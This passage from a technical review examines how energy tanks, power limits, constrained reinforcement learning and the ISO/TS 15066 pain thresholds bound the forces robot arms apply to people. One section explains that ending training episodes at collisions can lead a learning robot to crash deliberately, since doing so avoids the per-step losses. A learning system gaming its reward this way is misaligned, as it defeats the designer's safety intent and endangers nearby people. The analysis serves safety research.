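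An energy tank also limits the energy the motors can add after the arm touches someone. A kinetic-energy cap limits only the impact, so the motors can keep pushing. If nothing refills the tank, the arm can transfer no more energy to a hand than its kinetic energy plus the energy in the tank. If these total 0.375 J, the force on a clamped hand cannot exceed 237 N in the spring model, whether it comes from the impact, the motors or both.

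The version by Benzi and colleagues lacks this protection. When an outside force slows the arm, the program adds the lost energy to the tank so that the robot can return to its task at full speed. If the arm has just put 0.375 J into a trapped hand, the tank gains the same amount for the arm to use again. If the arm put that energy into the hand too, the force would rise to 335 N and the tank would refill again. They prove a limit on the arm's kinetic energy at any moment, but not on the total energy that enters the hand.

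Tasks that require contact create another conflict. A robot that slides a cloth one metre against 5 N of friction uses 5 J. In the spring model, a robot with a tank large enough for this task could press a clamped hand with 866 N. If the designer makes the tank small enough to protect the hand, the robot stops wiping after a few centimetres.

### Limiting power

A power limit allows a large tank but restricts how fast the controller can draw from it. Brunner, Giacomini and colleagues limit power on a flying robot with "power valves", which they close as the tank runs low (*Energy Tank-Based Policies for Robust Aerial Physical Interaction with Moving Objects*, 2022). Califano and colleagues describe how a spike in the power drawn from the tank can also reveal that the robot has lost contact with a surface. A robot that was pressing hard may then lurch forward.

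A simple valve multiplies the command by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

γ = the smallest of 1, Pₘₐₓ/p and E/(p Δt)

Here p is the power the original command would use, Pₘₐₓ is the power limit, E is the energy in the tank and Δt is the length of a control step. Suppose a command would use 20 W, the limit is 10 W and each step lasts 10 ms. With plenty of energy in the tank, γ is 0.5. With only 0.05 J left, the tank can supply 5 W for that step, so γ falls to 0.25.

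The valve cannot limit an impact, because the energy is already in the moving arm. If the 3 kg arm from the earlier example hits a hand at 0.5 m/s and the valve closes at first touch, the arm still transfers energy at an average of about 15 W to a free hand, or 38 W to a clamped one, until the force peaks.

Power limits are more useful against the pressing that follows, though they don't limit force directly. A limit of 10 W allows 10 N at 1 m/s, 100 N at 0.1 m/s and any force once the arm stands still. The limit does slow the build-up of force. If the motors press on a clamped hand with constant power P, the force after time t is √(2kPt), where k is the stiffness of the contact. At 2 W, the force would reach 257 N in the 0.22 seconds that a UR10e typically needed to stop after detecting contact, so even a limit this low may not protect a hand.

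Limiting power and energy together is also difficult. Zanella and colleagues discuss an energy tank that uses control barrier functions to keep power below a limit. It can tightly restrict either energy or power at a given moment, but not both.

### Why passivity is not safety

Engineers mainly use energy tanks to make a robot passive. A passive robot cannot release more energy than it has stored or received. If V is its stored energy, including the tank, then

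V(t) − V(0) ≤ energy received from outside between 0 and t

Passivity keeps contact stable. When a passive robot touches any other passive object, such as a spring, a table or a sponge, their interaction cannot make their motion grow out of control. The designer does not need a model of the object to ensure this.

Passivity sets no particular limit on the energy stored at the start. A 3 kg arm with 50 J in its energy tank can accelerate to 5.8 m/s and hit someone while remaining passive. Califano and colleagues warn that a robot can release a large but finite store in a short time. The tank does not alter the controller's commands while it has energy, so a robot with an oversized tank can be formally passive and behave just as it would without the tank.

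A robot also does not have to be passive to be safe. A walking robot needs a continuous supply of energy, but it can be harmless if it is light and slow. People are not passive either, since their muscles can add energy to the contact. Califano and colleagues also point out circular designs in which a safety mechanism destroys passivity and an energy tank then restores it. They ask why a controller that is already safe needs the tank.

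### Energy limits during learning

*Learning passive policies with virtual energy tanks in robotics* (2023) combines tanks with reinforcement learning in two ways, by adding a tank to any finished policy or by training a policy that is passive from the start. It, too, treats safety and passivity as separate goals.

In *Passivity-Centric Safe Reinforcement Learning for Contact-Rich Robotic Tasks*, Zhang, Solak and colleagues (2025) limited both the energy in the tank and the flow from it. These limits were constraints during training, and a filter applied them to the policy's output during deployment. The team compared four types of policy in simulation and on a Franka arm.

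In the experiments, ordinary reinforcement learning could not guarantee passivity. The full method kept the robot passive and completed the task without exceeding its force limit. Policies trained with the energy constraints took longer to learn but used energy more efficiently afterwards. This suggests a reason to include the limits in training even when a filter will enforce them later, since the policy can learn to work within them. The hardware evidence is limited, with only three runs per set-up. The absence of force violations also doesn't show that passivity made the contact gentle, because the method limited force as well.

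*Contact-Safe Reinforcement Learning with ProMP Reparameterization and Energy Awareness* (Huang, Gong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called PPT. The policy adjusts the weights of a few smooth curves that together describe a whole arm movement, instead of choosing a new velocity at each step. A spring-like controller follows this path, and a tank with a power valve scales down the controller's commands.

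The energy tank in this design is never refilled. The program subtracts the absolute value of the power, so braking uses up the budget just as accelerating does. A task that uses 0.5 W on average for 20 seconds needs a tank of at least 10 J. The power limit therefore has to provide most of the protection during a long task.

In one test, a Franka arm had to slide a plastic cylinder through a printed maze about a metre long, using touch but no camera or map. It had practised only in simulated straight corridors. The researchers compared PPT with a policy that chose a velocity at every step, using the same tank and power limit for both.

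| Real maze | PPT | Step-by-step policy |
|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 89% | 60% |
| Force at the wrist, 95th percentile | 8.5 N | 11.2 N |
| Time above the power limit | 2.3% | 3.1% |
| Progress within the time limit (0 to 1) | 0.70 | 0.76 |

PPT was more reliable and somewhat gentler, while the step-by-step policy got slightly further in the time available. Since both robots had a tank, the comparison shows the benefit of smooth paths but doesn't test the energy limits. The evidence that the tank helps comes mainly from simulated box pushing, where the path-based policy without a tank learned quickly but sometimes got worse again. The policy with a tank had the lowest power peaks.

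The paper says that the tank reliably enforced the power limit, but both robots exceeded it part of the time. This is probably because the valve scales the power of the commanded force, while the measurement uses the force estimated at the wrist, which also reflects the arm's momentum when it hits a wall. The paper doesn't give the limit in watts, so it is hard to judge how dangerous the excess was.

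### ContactRL's force reward

ContactRL combines an energy cap with a reward for gentle contact. Mulkana and colleagues first trained the policy in simulation without the cap. The force part of the reward is 50 minus the contact force in newtons. They write it as two cases, a reward below 50 N and a penalty above it, but both cases follow the same straight line, so the threshold only marks where this part changes sign. Increasing the force from 49 to 51 N lowers the reward by two points, the same as increasing it from 9 to 11 N.

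As printed, the smoothness term rewards abrupt changes between steps, but the text says it penalizes them, so a minus sign is probably missing.

The researchers trained five versions with different weights and tested them in 1,000 simulated runs.

| Version | Reaching | Force | Smoothness | Step size near the hand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 52% of runs above 50 N |
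| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 13% above 50 N |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | Overly cautious movement |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | Approach still too abrupt |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.2% above 50 N |

The first two versions give the clearest result because they differ only in the force reward. Adding it did not slow the robot. The later improvement came from three changes together. Force feedback alone was evidently not enough, and the robot also had to learn how to approach the hand.

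The researchers then compared the fifth version with two learners that treat excessive force as a constraint cost. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) restricts each policy update so that the expected cost stays within its limit. SAC-Lagrangian adjusts the cost's weight automatically during training.

| | ContactRL | CPO | SAC-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 87.17% | 33.33% | 55.60% |
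| Mean time | 0.50 s | 0.35 s | 1.08 s |
| Mean force | 9.9 N | 6.1 N | 14.8 N |
| Number of violations | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| Violation rate | 0.20% | 2.41% | 0.20% |

ContactRL's main advantage was its higher task completion rate. SAC-Lagrangian had just as few violations, and CPO had a lower mean force, although CPO's forces varied far more.

Some of these numbers conflict. The paper gives ContactRL's success rate as both 87.7% and 87.17%. It also gives its violation rate as 0.2% but reports one violation in 1,000 runs, which is 0.1%. No single number of runs explains both methods' violation rates, because one violation is 0.2% of 500 runs, while CPO's seven are 2.41% of about 290. The violation rates are therefore less precise than they look, though the difference between 0.1% and 0.2% hardly matters in practice.

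The simulated forces may also be too low. The simulated hand was a flat 0.5 kg plate, and the simulator ran at 60 steps per second. If it treated contact as rigid and resolved an impact in one step, a 0.93 kg gripper hitting the plate at 0.80 m/s would produce a reading of about 16 N. The spring model, with the usual hand stiffness of 75 N/mm, gives 125 N for the same collision. A run that stays below 50 N in simulation could therefore hit a real hand much harder.

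### The handover trials

Mulkana and colleagues added the energy filter because the policy alone could not guarantee safety when they randomly varied its actions. In simulation, the filter made the approach smoother and removed late bursts of speed.

The 360 real handovers used the filter. Each of the 12 participants held five objects in two positions, with three attempts per combination. A sensor in the robot's wrist recorded the force 250 times a second. The highest force was below 3 N in most trials and below 7 N in 95%.

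Forces were highest with the cylinder and the screw and lowest with the cube. They were also higher when the hand was closer to the robot. The statistics for these comparisons are consistent with eight participants rather than twelve, so the analysis may have excluded some participants.

The participants probably helped to keep the forces low. The researchers had told them to be cautious, and some moved their hands slightly to complete the pickup. This help mattered because the robot came within a centimetre of its target in only half of 30 separate reaching trials. The wrist sensor may also have missed part of any sharp impact.

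Even so, 360 handovers without a reading above 10 N are good evidence that the system was gentle under these conditions, but much weaker evidence of what would happen at the filter's limit. In the spring model, a 0.93 kg gripper moving at only 0.06 m/s produces a peak force of 10 N on a free hand. If the model is roughly right, the gripper touched people at less than a tenth of the permitted 0.80 m/s, and the filter did little to keep the forces low at that moment.

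### Whether 0.30 J can guarantee 50 N

The energy cap limits momentum to 0.93 × 0.80, or about 0.75 N·s, but it does not control how quickly the hand absorbs that momentum, which depends on stiffness. Mulkana and colleagues do not account for this when they claim that the cap keeps the force below 50 N. They reason that limiting kinetic energy limits force because force depends on how quickly momentum changes.

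For a clamped hand with a stiffness of 75 N/mm, the spring model gives

F = √(2kE) = √(2 × 75,000 × 0.30) ≈ 212 N

The gripper would come to rest in about 5.5 ms. A free hand would still receive about 133 N. To keep the force on the clamped hand to 50 N, the energy cap would have to be about 0.017 J, one eighteenth of the 0.30 J used. With a 0.30 J cap, the force would stay below 50 N only if the hand were 18 times softer than the model assumes.

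The spring model is only approximate, and it overestimated the average force in the UR10e tests described earlier. But even with no further push from the motors, the guarantee would hold only if the model were wrong by a factor of four.

Assuming a fixed mass weakens the guarantee further, because an arm's effective mass changes with its posture. *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* reports measurements from 2020 in which a UR10e and a KUKA arm hit a sensor at different distances and heights, and partly explains the variation in force by changes in effective mass. A filter that assumes 0.93 kg allows 0.80 m/s in every posture, even when the arm would hit the hand with a much larger effective mass.

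The table shows what this could mean if the effective mass were 3 kg.

| | Mass of 0.93 kg | Mass of 3 kg |
|---|---|---|
| Kinetic energy at 0.80 m/s | 0.30 J | 0.97 J |
| Peak force on a free hand | 133 N | 156 N |
| Peak force on a clamped hand | 212 N | 381 N |
| Highest speed for 50 N, free hand | 0.30 m/s | 0.26 m/s |
| Highest speed for 50 N, clamped hand | 0.19 m/s | 0.11 m/s |

An energy cap could still keep the contact force within the 50 N limit if the designer calculated the cap from the hand's stiffness and the arm's largest effective mass during the task. The robot could move quickly towards the hand and slow to about 0.1 m/s for the last few centimetres. The designer could then test the limit directly by driving the arm into a force-measuring device at the permitted speed, as Thumm and colleagues did.

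## From single contacts to a learning objective

A force reading or an energy estimate describes one moment of one contact. Learning algorithms use totals over a run and averages over many runs, so the designer also has to decide how to combine contacts. This choice matters because two policies with the same total can do very different amounts of harm.

### Twenty taps or one blow

Suppose that in each run, one policy touches an object twenty times at 5 N and another touches it once at 100 N. The table scores both policies in four ways, using the peak force of each contact.

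| Score | Twenty contacts of 5 N | One contact of 100 N | Harm it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of force | 100 | 100 | Gradual wear |
| Sum of squared force | 500 | 10,000 | Harm that grows with absorbed energy |
| Count above 50 N | 0 | 1 | Harm with a known threshold |
| Maximum force | 5 | 100 | Breakage at the worst contact |

The sum of force is the same for both policies, which is reasonable for a rubber fingertip that wears down a little with every newton, but not for an egg. In the spring model, a struck body stores energy F²/2k, so the sum of squared forces is proportional to the total energy the contacts put into it. The count suits a part that cracks at 50 N, but it scores 51 N and 500 N the same and ignores any number of contacts at 49 N. The maximum ignores repetition, so a hundred blows of 100 N score no worse than one.

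The maximum is also awkward to learn from, because reinforcement learning algorithms add up costs step by step. *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2023) solves this by keeping a running maximum and counting only increases in it as costs. If a robot makes contacts of 5, 20, 15 and 100 N, the costs are 5, 15, 0 and 80, which add up to the maximum of 100. The algorithm needs the running maximum as an input, since a 60 N contact adds 40 after a peak of 20 N but nothing after a peak of 100 N. After one hard contact, the robot can therefore repeat it for the rest of the run without adding to the total.

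Discounting can also give late contacts too little weight. With a discount factor of 0.99, an impact at step 300 counts only 5% as much as the same impact at the start. For a robot that acts 20 times a second, step 300 comes just 15 seconds into the run. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) avoids this by limiting the undiscounted total cost of each run. It uses discounting only inside the network that estimates future costs.

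### Penalties and budgets

The simplest way to use the score is to multiply it by a fixed weight and subtract the result from the reward. Kahn and colleagues found with their simulated drone that increasing this weight does not always make the robot safer. Hao (2026) found much the same in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, using a simulated Franka arm that had to reach past two pillars.

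With a penalty of 0.2 for each step inside a pillar, the gripper learned to pass about 10 mm from the surface. Raising the penalty to 5 left the gap at 10 mm, and raising it to 10 widened the gap only to 17 mm. A separate proximity penalty, which began 8 cm from the surface, produced a gap of 48 mm. The collision penalty is zero everywhere outside the pillar, so it treats a 1 mm gap the same as a 5 cm gap, and training favors the shorter path. Hao also widened the pillars from a radius of 3 cm to 5.5 cm without retraining. The arm reached its goal without a collision in 89% of runs if it had learned with the proximity penalty, but in only 9% to 18% if it had learned with the collision penalties alone.

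The alternative is a budget on the expected cost. Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, describe the usual way to enforce one. Let R be the policy's expected total reward, C its expected total cost and d the budget. The algorithm gives the cost an adjustable weight λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, and alternates between two steps:

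1. Change the policy to increase R − λ(C − d).
2. Change the multiplier to max(0, λ + η(C − d)), where η is a small step size.

For example, suppose the budget is one hard contact per run, η is 0.5 and λ starts at zero. If the policy averages five hard contacts per run, λ rises to 2. If the next policy averages three, λ rises to 3. If the one after that averages 0.6, λ falls to 2.8. When training settles, the policy has in effect learned with a fixed penalty whose weight the algorithm found from the designer's contact budget.

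The multiplier responds late because it accumulates past overruns. It keeps rising until the cost falls below the budget, then takes time to come down. *CaT* (Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues, 2024) warns that such methods are often unstable because they are sensitive to their settings. A budget can also reduce task success. In the ContactRL comparison, both constrained learners completed far fewer runs than the penalized policy.

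### Why an average permits a severe blow

Suppose the designer requires the peak force to average at most 10 N over many runs. A policy that peaks at 5 N in 95 runs and at 100 N in the other five meets this requirement, because its average is 9.75 N. The gentle runs offset the violent ones in the average, but they do not lessen the injury if the robot crushes someone's hand. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) make this objection to expected-cost budgets in general, which can permit rare but catastrophic failures.

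A budget on a yes-or-no cost protects better because it can limit the probability of a violation. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how to set the cost. For a run of N steps and a permitted violation probability δ, each unsafe step has a cost of 1 − δ/N, each safe step has a cost of −δ/N, and the expected total must not exceed zero. A run's total is its number of unsafe steps minus δ, so the expected number of unsafe steps is at most δ, and so is the probability of having at least one. The guarantee is exact when the costs are not discounted.

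This limit can be stricter than the designer intended. If δ is 1% and each bad contact lasts 50 steps, the limit allows only one bad run in 5,000. It also does not restrict how hard the robot hits someone in that run.

Another approach is to measure the worst outcomes directly. The value at risk (VaR) is a high percentile of the cost, such as the level that 90% of runs do not exceed. The conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost of the runs beyond that percentile. For the policy above, the 90% VaR is still 5 N, but the CVaR is 52.5 N because it includes the rare high-force runs.

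Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, identify simulated navigation policies that meet their budget on average but exceed it in the worst 10% of runs. CVaR can also be used in training. The robot navigation method described above keeps it within a budget, while Enwerem, Puranic and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Control*, add it to the training objective as a weighted term. Their simulated wheeled robot reached its goal more often and collided less than a version that ignored risk.

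CVaR is still an average. If a robot delivers one 500 N blow in 1,000 runs and peaks at 5 N in the rest, the peak forces in its worst 10% of runs average 9.95 N, which would meet a 10 N limit.

Rare blows are also hard to learn from. If one run in 1,000 contains a severe blow, a batch of 100 runs has only about a 10% chance of including one. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that estimates based on counting violations or on CVaR break down when violations are this rare. Its alternative uses Cantelli's inequality, which bounds the probability of exceeding a limit L from the mean m and standard deviation s of the cost:

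probability ≤ s² / (s² + (L − m)²)

With a mean of 10 N, a standard deviation of 5 N and a limit of 50 N, the bound is 1.5%, even if no run in the batch came near 50 N. But the mean and standard deviation are estimated from that same batch, so if severe blows have a separate cause, such as a slipping cable, a batch without such a blow would make the robot look safer than it is.

The strictest option is a limit at every step, which *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) distinguishes from a budget on the total. With a limit at every step, gentle contacts cannot offset a violent one. However, learning algorithms usually explore by choosing actions partly at random, and *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* (2023) notes that this makes it hard to reduce the probability of a violation to zero. A designer who needs such a limit usually has to enforce it outside the policy, with a safety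 filter.

### Breaking the budget while learning

A budget normally applies to the policy that training should produce, not to collisions during training. At the start, λ is low and the algorithm has learned little about which actions lead to contact. Suppose a robot makes one hard contact per run for its first 500 runs and then meets a budget of 0.01 per run. It would make 500 hard contacts in those first runs and about 100 in the next 10,000. On hardware, most of the damage would occur before the policy met its budget.

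The problem is worse for off-policy algorithms, which learn from data collected by other policies, including their own earlier versions. They are attractive for real robots because they reuse data and so need fewer trials. But Li and colleagues explain that they tend to underestimate future costs, because the search for low-cost actions favours those whose cost the network estimates too low. These algorithms also explore with actions that differ from those of the policy being trained, so limiting that policy's cost does not automatically limit the cost of exploration.

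Li and colleagues' method, COX-Q, also limits exploration. When the expected cost is within the budget, the robot explores in the direction of higher reward. When it is over the budget, the robot looks for a direction that improves both reward and cost. The algorithm shortens any exploratory change that would push the expected cost over the budget. These steps all depend on the cost estimates. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates are unreliable early in training, so the method does not effectively control the cost of collecting data during that period.

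### What a filter removes from the data

A safety filter can prevent many of these early collisions, but it also changes what the robot learns. Suppose a policy commands 1.2 m/s toward a hand, and the filter reduces it to 0.2 m/s. The program can record either command with the gentle contact that follows. If it records 1.2 m/s, the policy learns that this command is harmless, which is true only while the filter is running. If it records 0.2 m/s, the policy learns accurately, but only about slow contact. Neither record shows how harmful contact at 1.2 m/s would have been.

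*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compares ways of recording the filter's interventions. Recording the altered command suits off-policy algorithms better than on-policy ones, which need data on the actions their own policy chose. The program can also penalize the policy whenever the filter intervenes, which partly replaces the missing cost.

In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) tested such a penalty on a simulated drone flying a figure of eight. The penalty was a weight times the squared difference between the original and altered commands. They trained every version in the table with the filter, then tested each version with and without it. The highest possible score was 250.

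| Weight on corrections | Score with filter | Score without filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 213 | 11 |
| 1 | 214 | 31 |
| 10 | 211 | 211 |
| 100 | 202 | 202 |

With a low weight, the drone could barely do its task without the filter. A higher weight removed this dependence with little loss of performance. It did not make the policy safe on its own, because every version broke the limits on position, speed or tilt when run without the filter.

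During training, the filtered drones broke these limits in about 0.2% of steps, compared with 67% to 83% for drones trained without the filter. The gap exaggerates the danger of unfiltered training, because the path extended slightly beyond the permitted area, so even a drone that followed it perfectly would have broken the limits. The filter could still allow violations, because the researchers had softened its limits so that it could always find a command.

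Dependence on a filter need not be a problem if the filter stays on. Oh and colleagues prove that a policy trained with a perfect filter can become as good as the best policy that never fails, provided the robot keeps the same filter after training. A perfect filter intervenes only when an action would cause a failure immediately or make a later one unavoidable. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) also uses the same filter during and after training, so that the policy learns to avoid unnecessary interventions.

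In Oh and colleagues' tests, a simulated car had no violations during training when its filter checked that the car could still come to a safe stop after each action. A filter that relied on a learned estimate of danger allowed some violations, though fewer than occurred in training without one. The car was always safe once it stopped, but stopping may not be enough for an arm, because an arm that stops while pressing on a trapped hand keeps pressing on it.

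A learned filter can also get worse at recognizing violations as the robot improves, because the robot's recent data contain fewer of them. *FAITH* (2026) counters this by keeping earlier unsafe and nearly unsafe events in the training data. For a robot that learns on hardware, those events have to come from a simulator or from real accidents.

### Ending the episode at a collision

Many training programs end the episode, or run, when the robot collides, so it receives no later rewards or penalties. If the robot normally earns 1 point per step and has 100 steps left, a collision with a penalty of 10 lowers its total by 110 points. If it instead loses 1 point per step until it reaches its goal, and has little chance of getting there, the same collision saves it up to 90 points, so ending the episode can teach it to crash.

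This may explain why, in Hao's preliminary runs, the arm trained without the proximity penalty reached a collision rate of 100% when collisions ended the episode. Hao does not give a cause, but the published reward suggests one. A gripper that stays 0.3 m from its goal loses 0.35 points per step, or 35 points over a full run of 100 steps, while hitting a pillar subtracts 0.2 points and would stop further losses.

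Hao therefore let the episode continue after a collision. The simulated pillars were not solid, so the gripper could pass through one and still reach its goal. A real pillar would block the arm and might damage it, so the success rates in this study do not carry over to hardware. The warning about ending episodes still applies, because it depends on how the rewards add up and not on the physics.

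Ending a run at every violation can prevent learning, even when the rewards favour staying in the run. In simulated tests by Chane-Sane and colleagues, four-legged robots trained this way earned no reward. Their alternative, Constraints as Terminations, turns each violation into a probability of ending the run. If a foot exceeds its force limit by 10 N and the largest recent excess is about 40 N, the probability is 25%. The program lets the robot continue but reduces the value of its current and future rewards by 25%.

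As the robot becomes gentler, its largest recent violation shrinks, so the same 10 N violation brings a larger penalty. For less critical limits, such as joint speed, the program caps the probability at 5% early in training and later raises the cap to 25%. The resulting policy exceeded its torque limits 0.5% of the time, compared with 8% for another constrained method. It also earned more reward and then worked on a real robot.

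*SEA-Nav* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also made termination more likely as training went on. At first, a collision had a 10% chance of ending a simulated four-legged robot's episode, so the robot could keep exploring. The chance rose to 50% as the robot reached its goals more often. After most of these endings, the simulator returned the robot to its position and speed from about two seconds before the collision so that it could try again. Removing the whole scheme lowered the success rate in the hardest simulated rooms from 90% to 83% and raised the collision rate from 5% to 8%. The comparison does not show how much the rising probability and the repeated attempts each contributed.

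Little of this scheme would transfer to learning on hardware. Nobody can return a real robot to the exact position and speed it had before a crash, or undo the damage. The low initial probability also allows repeated collisions when the robot is least skilled. Training took about 197 million steps, or roughly 46 days of continuous driving for one real robot. The real robot in the study used only the finished policy and still collided in 10% to 20% of trials, depending on the course.

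Wang and colleagues gave their simulated wheeled robots a collision budget, the number of collisions allowed before the program reset the scene. Robots with a budget of two reached success rates of 50%, 70% and 80% at least 36.7% sooner than robots reset after every collision. In an unfamiliar environment, their final success rate was 80%, compared with 74% for the robots reset after every collision. A budget of 50 did worse than resetting after every collision, probably because the robots filled their training data with near-identical collisions against the same obstacle.

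These gains are measured in training steps, but on hardware the number of collisions matters too. In a version that discarded near-identical collisions from the training data, the robots collided 231 times with a budget of two and 5,587 times with a budget of 50. Wang and colleagues do not give the number for robots reset after every collision, so it is unclear whether a budget of two would reduce damage. It could reduce labour, since someone often has to reset a real robot by hand.

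Their way of recording collisions would be easier to transfer to a real robot. The program marks each collision as the end of an episode in the data, even when the robot keeps going, so later rewards cannot offset the collision's cost. A real robot could do the same after stopping its motors and backing away from a hard contact.

A designer can also assign a cost before the episode ends. The robot navigation method with the CVaR budget assigns a cost when the robot comes within a danger distance of an obstacle and ends the episode only at a shorter collision distance. For a robot that has to touch things, the designer might assign a cost to contact forces above 20 N and end the episode above 50 N. The robot could then learn from contacts that are slightly too hard before it makes one that does damage.

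## Pain limits in robot safety standards

The threshold in a cost such as "1 if the contact force exceeds 50 N" needs a justification. For contact with people, engineers usually take the threshold from ISO/TS 15066, which lists a permitted force and pressure for each region of the body. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* (Behrens et al., 2022) summarises the standard's rule: every unintended contact is a hazard and must stay below the onset of pain, and even slight injuries are unacceptable.

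In 2025 ISO revised ISO 10218-2, its standard for industrial robot systems, and copied the pain limits from ISO/TS 15066 unchanged into Annex M. Zanella and colleagues therefore treat the two documents as equivalent for these limits. The revised standard also no longer treats a robot as "collaborative" in itself, so an engineer now has to validate the whole application.

### The Mainz experiment

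The pressure limits come from a study at the University of Mainz. Muttray, Melia and colleagues (2014), in *Kollaborierende Roboter*, tested 100 healthy adults aged 18 to 66, 40 of them metalworkers, at 29 places on the body. A machine pressed a square probe with rounded edges and a face of about 1.9 cm² against the skin. The force rose by 5 N per second, or 2 N per second at three sensitive places on the head and neck. As soon as the pressure became painful, the volunteer pressed a button and the probe withdrew. The researchers did this three times at each place.

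| | Chewing muscle | Pad of the index finger |
|---|---|---|
| Median force at pain onset | 15 N | 58 N |
| 10th to 90th percentile | 9 to 26 N | 35 to 102 N |
| Median peak pressure at pain onset | 66 N/cm² | 185 N/cm² |
| 10th to 90th percentile | 34 to 182 N/cm² | 84 to 341 N/cm² |

The peak pressures are much higher than force divided by area. A force of 58 N spread evenly over the probe would give only 31 N/cm², a sixth of the measured peak. Most of the force passed through the probe's corners and edges, where some volunteers felt the pain. The sensor film on the probe could not cover the corners, so the researchers extrapolated the pressure there. This makes the pressure thresholds less certain than the force thresholds.

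Women had lower force thresholds than men at every place, and metalworkers had higher ones than other volunteers almost everywhere. Age made little difference.

The researchers also inspected the skin after each of the 12,047 measurements and found 16 small bruises on 10 people, none after the first measurement at a given place. They conclude that the pain-onset threshold is a safe limit for clamping forces in healthy people. But the probe withdrew at each volunteer's own threshold, so someone who felt pain at 34 N/cm² was never tested at 100 N/cm². The study is good evidence that people can safely tolerate pressure up to their own threshold, but weaker evidence for a single limit that applies to everyone.

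ISO/TS 15066 sets its pain limits at the 75th percentile of volunteers' pain thresholds, so about three quarters of the volunteers would already have reported pain at the limit. For the chewing muscle, the limit is 110 N/cm², while the median threshold is 66 N/cm².

The force limits, unlike the pressure limits, originated in injury data. According to DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements*, the insurers' research institute searched the literature and databases for injuries from external loads and derived its first reference limits from them. Zanella and colleagues describe these earlier force levels as associated with a low risk of minor injury. One row of the ISO table can therefore combine a pressure at which volunteers reported pain with a force derived from injury records.

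### Three rows of the table

The table gives the ISO/TS 15066 values for three body regions. The last two rows apply the spring model to the 3 kg arm from the earlier examples.

| | Face | Chest | Hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force limit, sustained pressing | 65 N | 140 N | 140 N |
| Pressure limit, sustained pressing | 110 N/cm² | 120 to 170 N/cm² | 190 to 300 N/cm² |
| Limits for a brief impact | No increase | Twice as high | Twice as high |
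| Stiffness | 75 N/mm | 25 N/mm | 75 N/mm |
| Effective mass | 4.4 kg | 40 kg | 0.6 kg |
| Highest speed, body part free | 0.18 m/s | 1.06 m/s | 1.45 m/s |
| Highest speed, body part clamped | 0.14 m/s | 0.51 m/s | 0.30 m/s |

The pressure limits for the chest and hand are ranges because the Mainz team tested two places on the chest and nine on the hand. The lowest value in the hand's range is the safest choice for a robot that cannot predict which part of the hand it will touch.

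A contact has to stay within both the force limit and the pressure limit. DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guide for designers, explains that pressure captures the effect of edges and corners, but a large padded surface can press very hard with almost no local pressure. The force limit is therefore needed to protect deeper tissue and prevent the robot from knocking someone over.

For an impact shorter than half a second, the specification doubles both limits for every region except the skull, forehead and face. DGUV tells designers to lay out the workplace so that the robot cannot touch the head, even when people misuse the system in foreseeable ways. If designers cannot fully ensure this, they must minimise and measure any contact with the head. The robot must never touch the eyes or larynx.

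The designer calculates these speeds by dividing the force limit by √(μk), as in the collision model. For a free hand, 280 / √(0.5 × 75,000) gives 1.45 m/s. For a clamped hand, μ rises to 3 kg and the permitted force falls to 140 N, so the speed drops to about a fifth of the free-hand value.

### Speed limits for a real arm

Zanella and colleagues calculated such limits for a Franka Panda arm without a gripper or payload. They placed the end of the arm, always facing down, at points on a 5 cm grid and worked out its effective mass in 20 directions at each point. They then averaged the permitted speeds for each body region and tested what happens when the designer knows less about the situation.

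| | Face | Chest | Hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average limit, free body part, calculated mass | 0.217 m/s | 1.546 m/s | 2.209 m/s |
| With the half-mass estimate instead | 70% | 57% | 90% |
| With the body part clamped instead | 85% | 49% | 26% |
| With both | 47% | 27% | 14% |

The hand has the highest speed limit when it is free, but its limit also falls the most when the robot might clamp it, from 2.209 m/s to about 0.31 m/s under the most cautious assumptions. If the robot also cannot identify which body part it might hit, it has to assume it could hit a face and keep to 0.10 m/s, about 5% of the free-hand limit. A robot that can detect where people's hands and heads are, and whether anything could trap them, can therefore work many times faster.

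However, the hand's speeds seem too high. In the formula, the 2.209 m/s average corresponds to a force limit of about 400 N, but the specification allows only 280 N. A 280 N limit would give an average of about 1.5 m/s and a most cautious value of about 0.22 m/s. The percentages stay the same because the error scales all the hand's speeds equally. The chest speeds also correspond to a force about 10% above the limit.

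As described earlier, the specification uses a free body part's mass even when the part is trapped, which matters much more for some regions than for others. Using the Franka's half-mass estimate of 5.5 kg, the speed allowed for contact with a hand would put about 450 N on a trapped hand, 3.2 times the permitted 140 N. For the chest, the force would exceed the limit by only 7%, because a 40 kg torso barely recoils from a light arm even when it is free to move.

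Zanella and colleagues found the largest gaps between the two speed limits for the neck, hands and arms, and attribute them to low stiffness combined with low mass. Only the mass can be responsible, because stiffness cancels out of the comparison and the hand is one of the stiffest regions in the table.

### Does a larger contact area allow a higher speed?

Zanella and colleagues state that the permitted speed is proportional to contact area, so doubling the area from 1 to 2 cm² doubles the speed. They reason that the permitted force equals the pressure limit times the area, but this ignores the separate limit on total force.

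Behrens and Pliske (2019), in *Human-Robot Collaboration*, give the full rule. The permitted force rises with area until it reaches the force limit, and beyond that point a larger area makes no difference. If the pressure is uniform, the crossover comes at the force limit divided by the pressure limit:

- For the face, 65 / 110 = 0.59 cm².
- For the most sensitive point on the hand, 140 / 190 = 0.74 cm².
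- For the breastbone, 140 / 120 = 1.17 cm².

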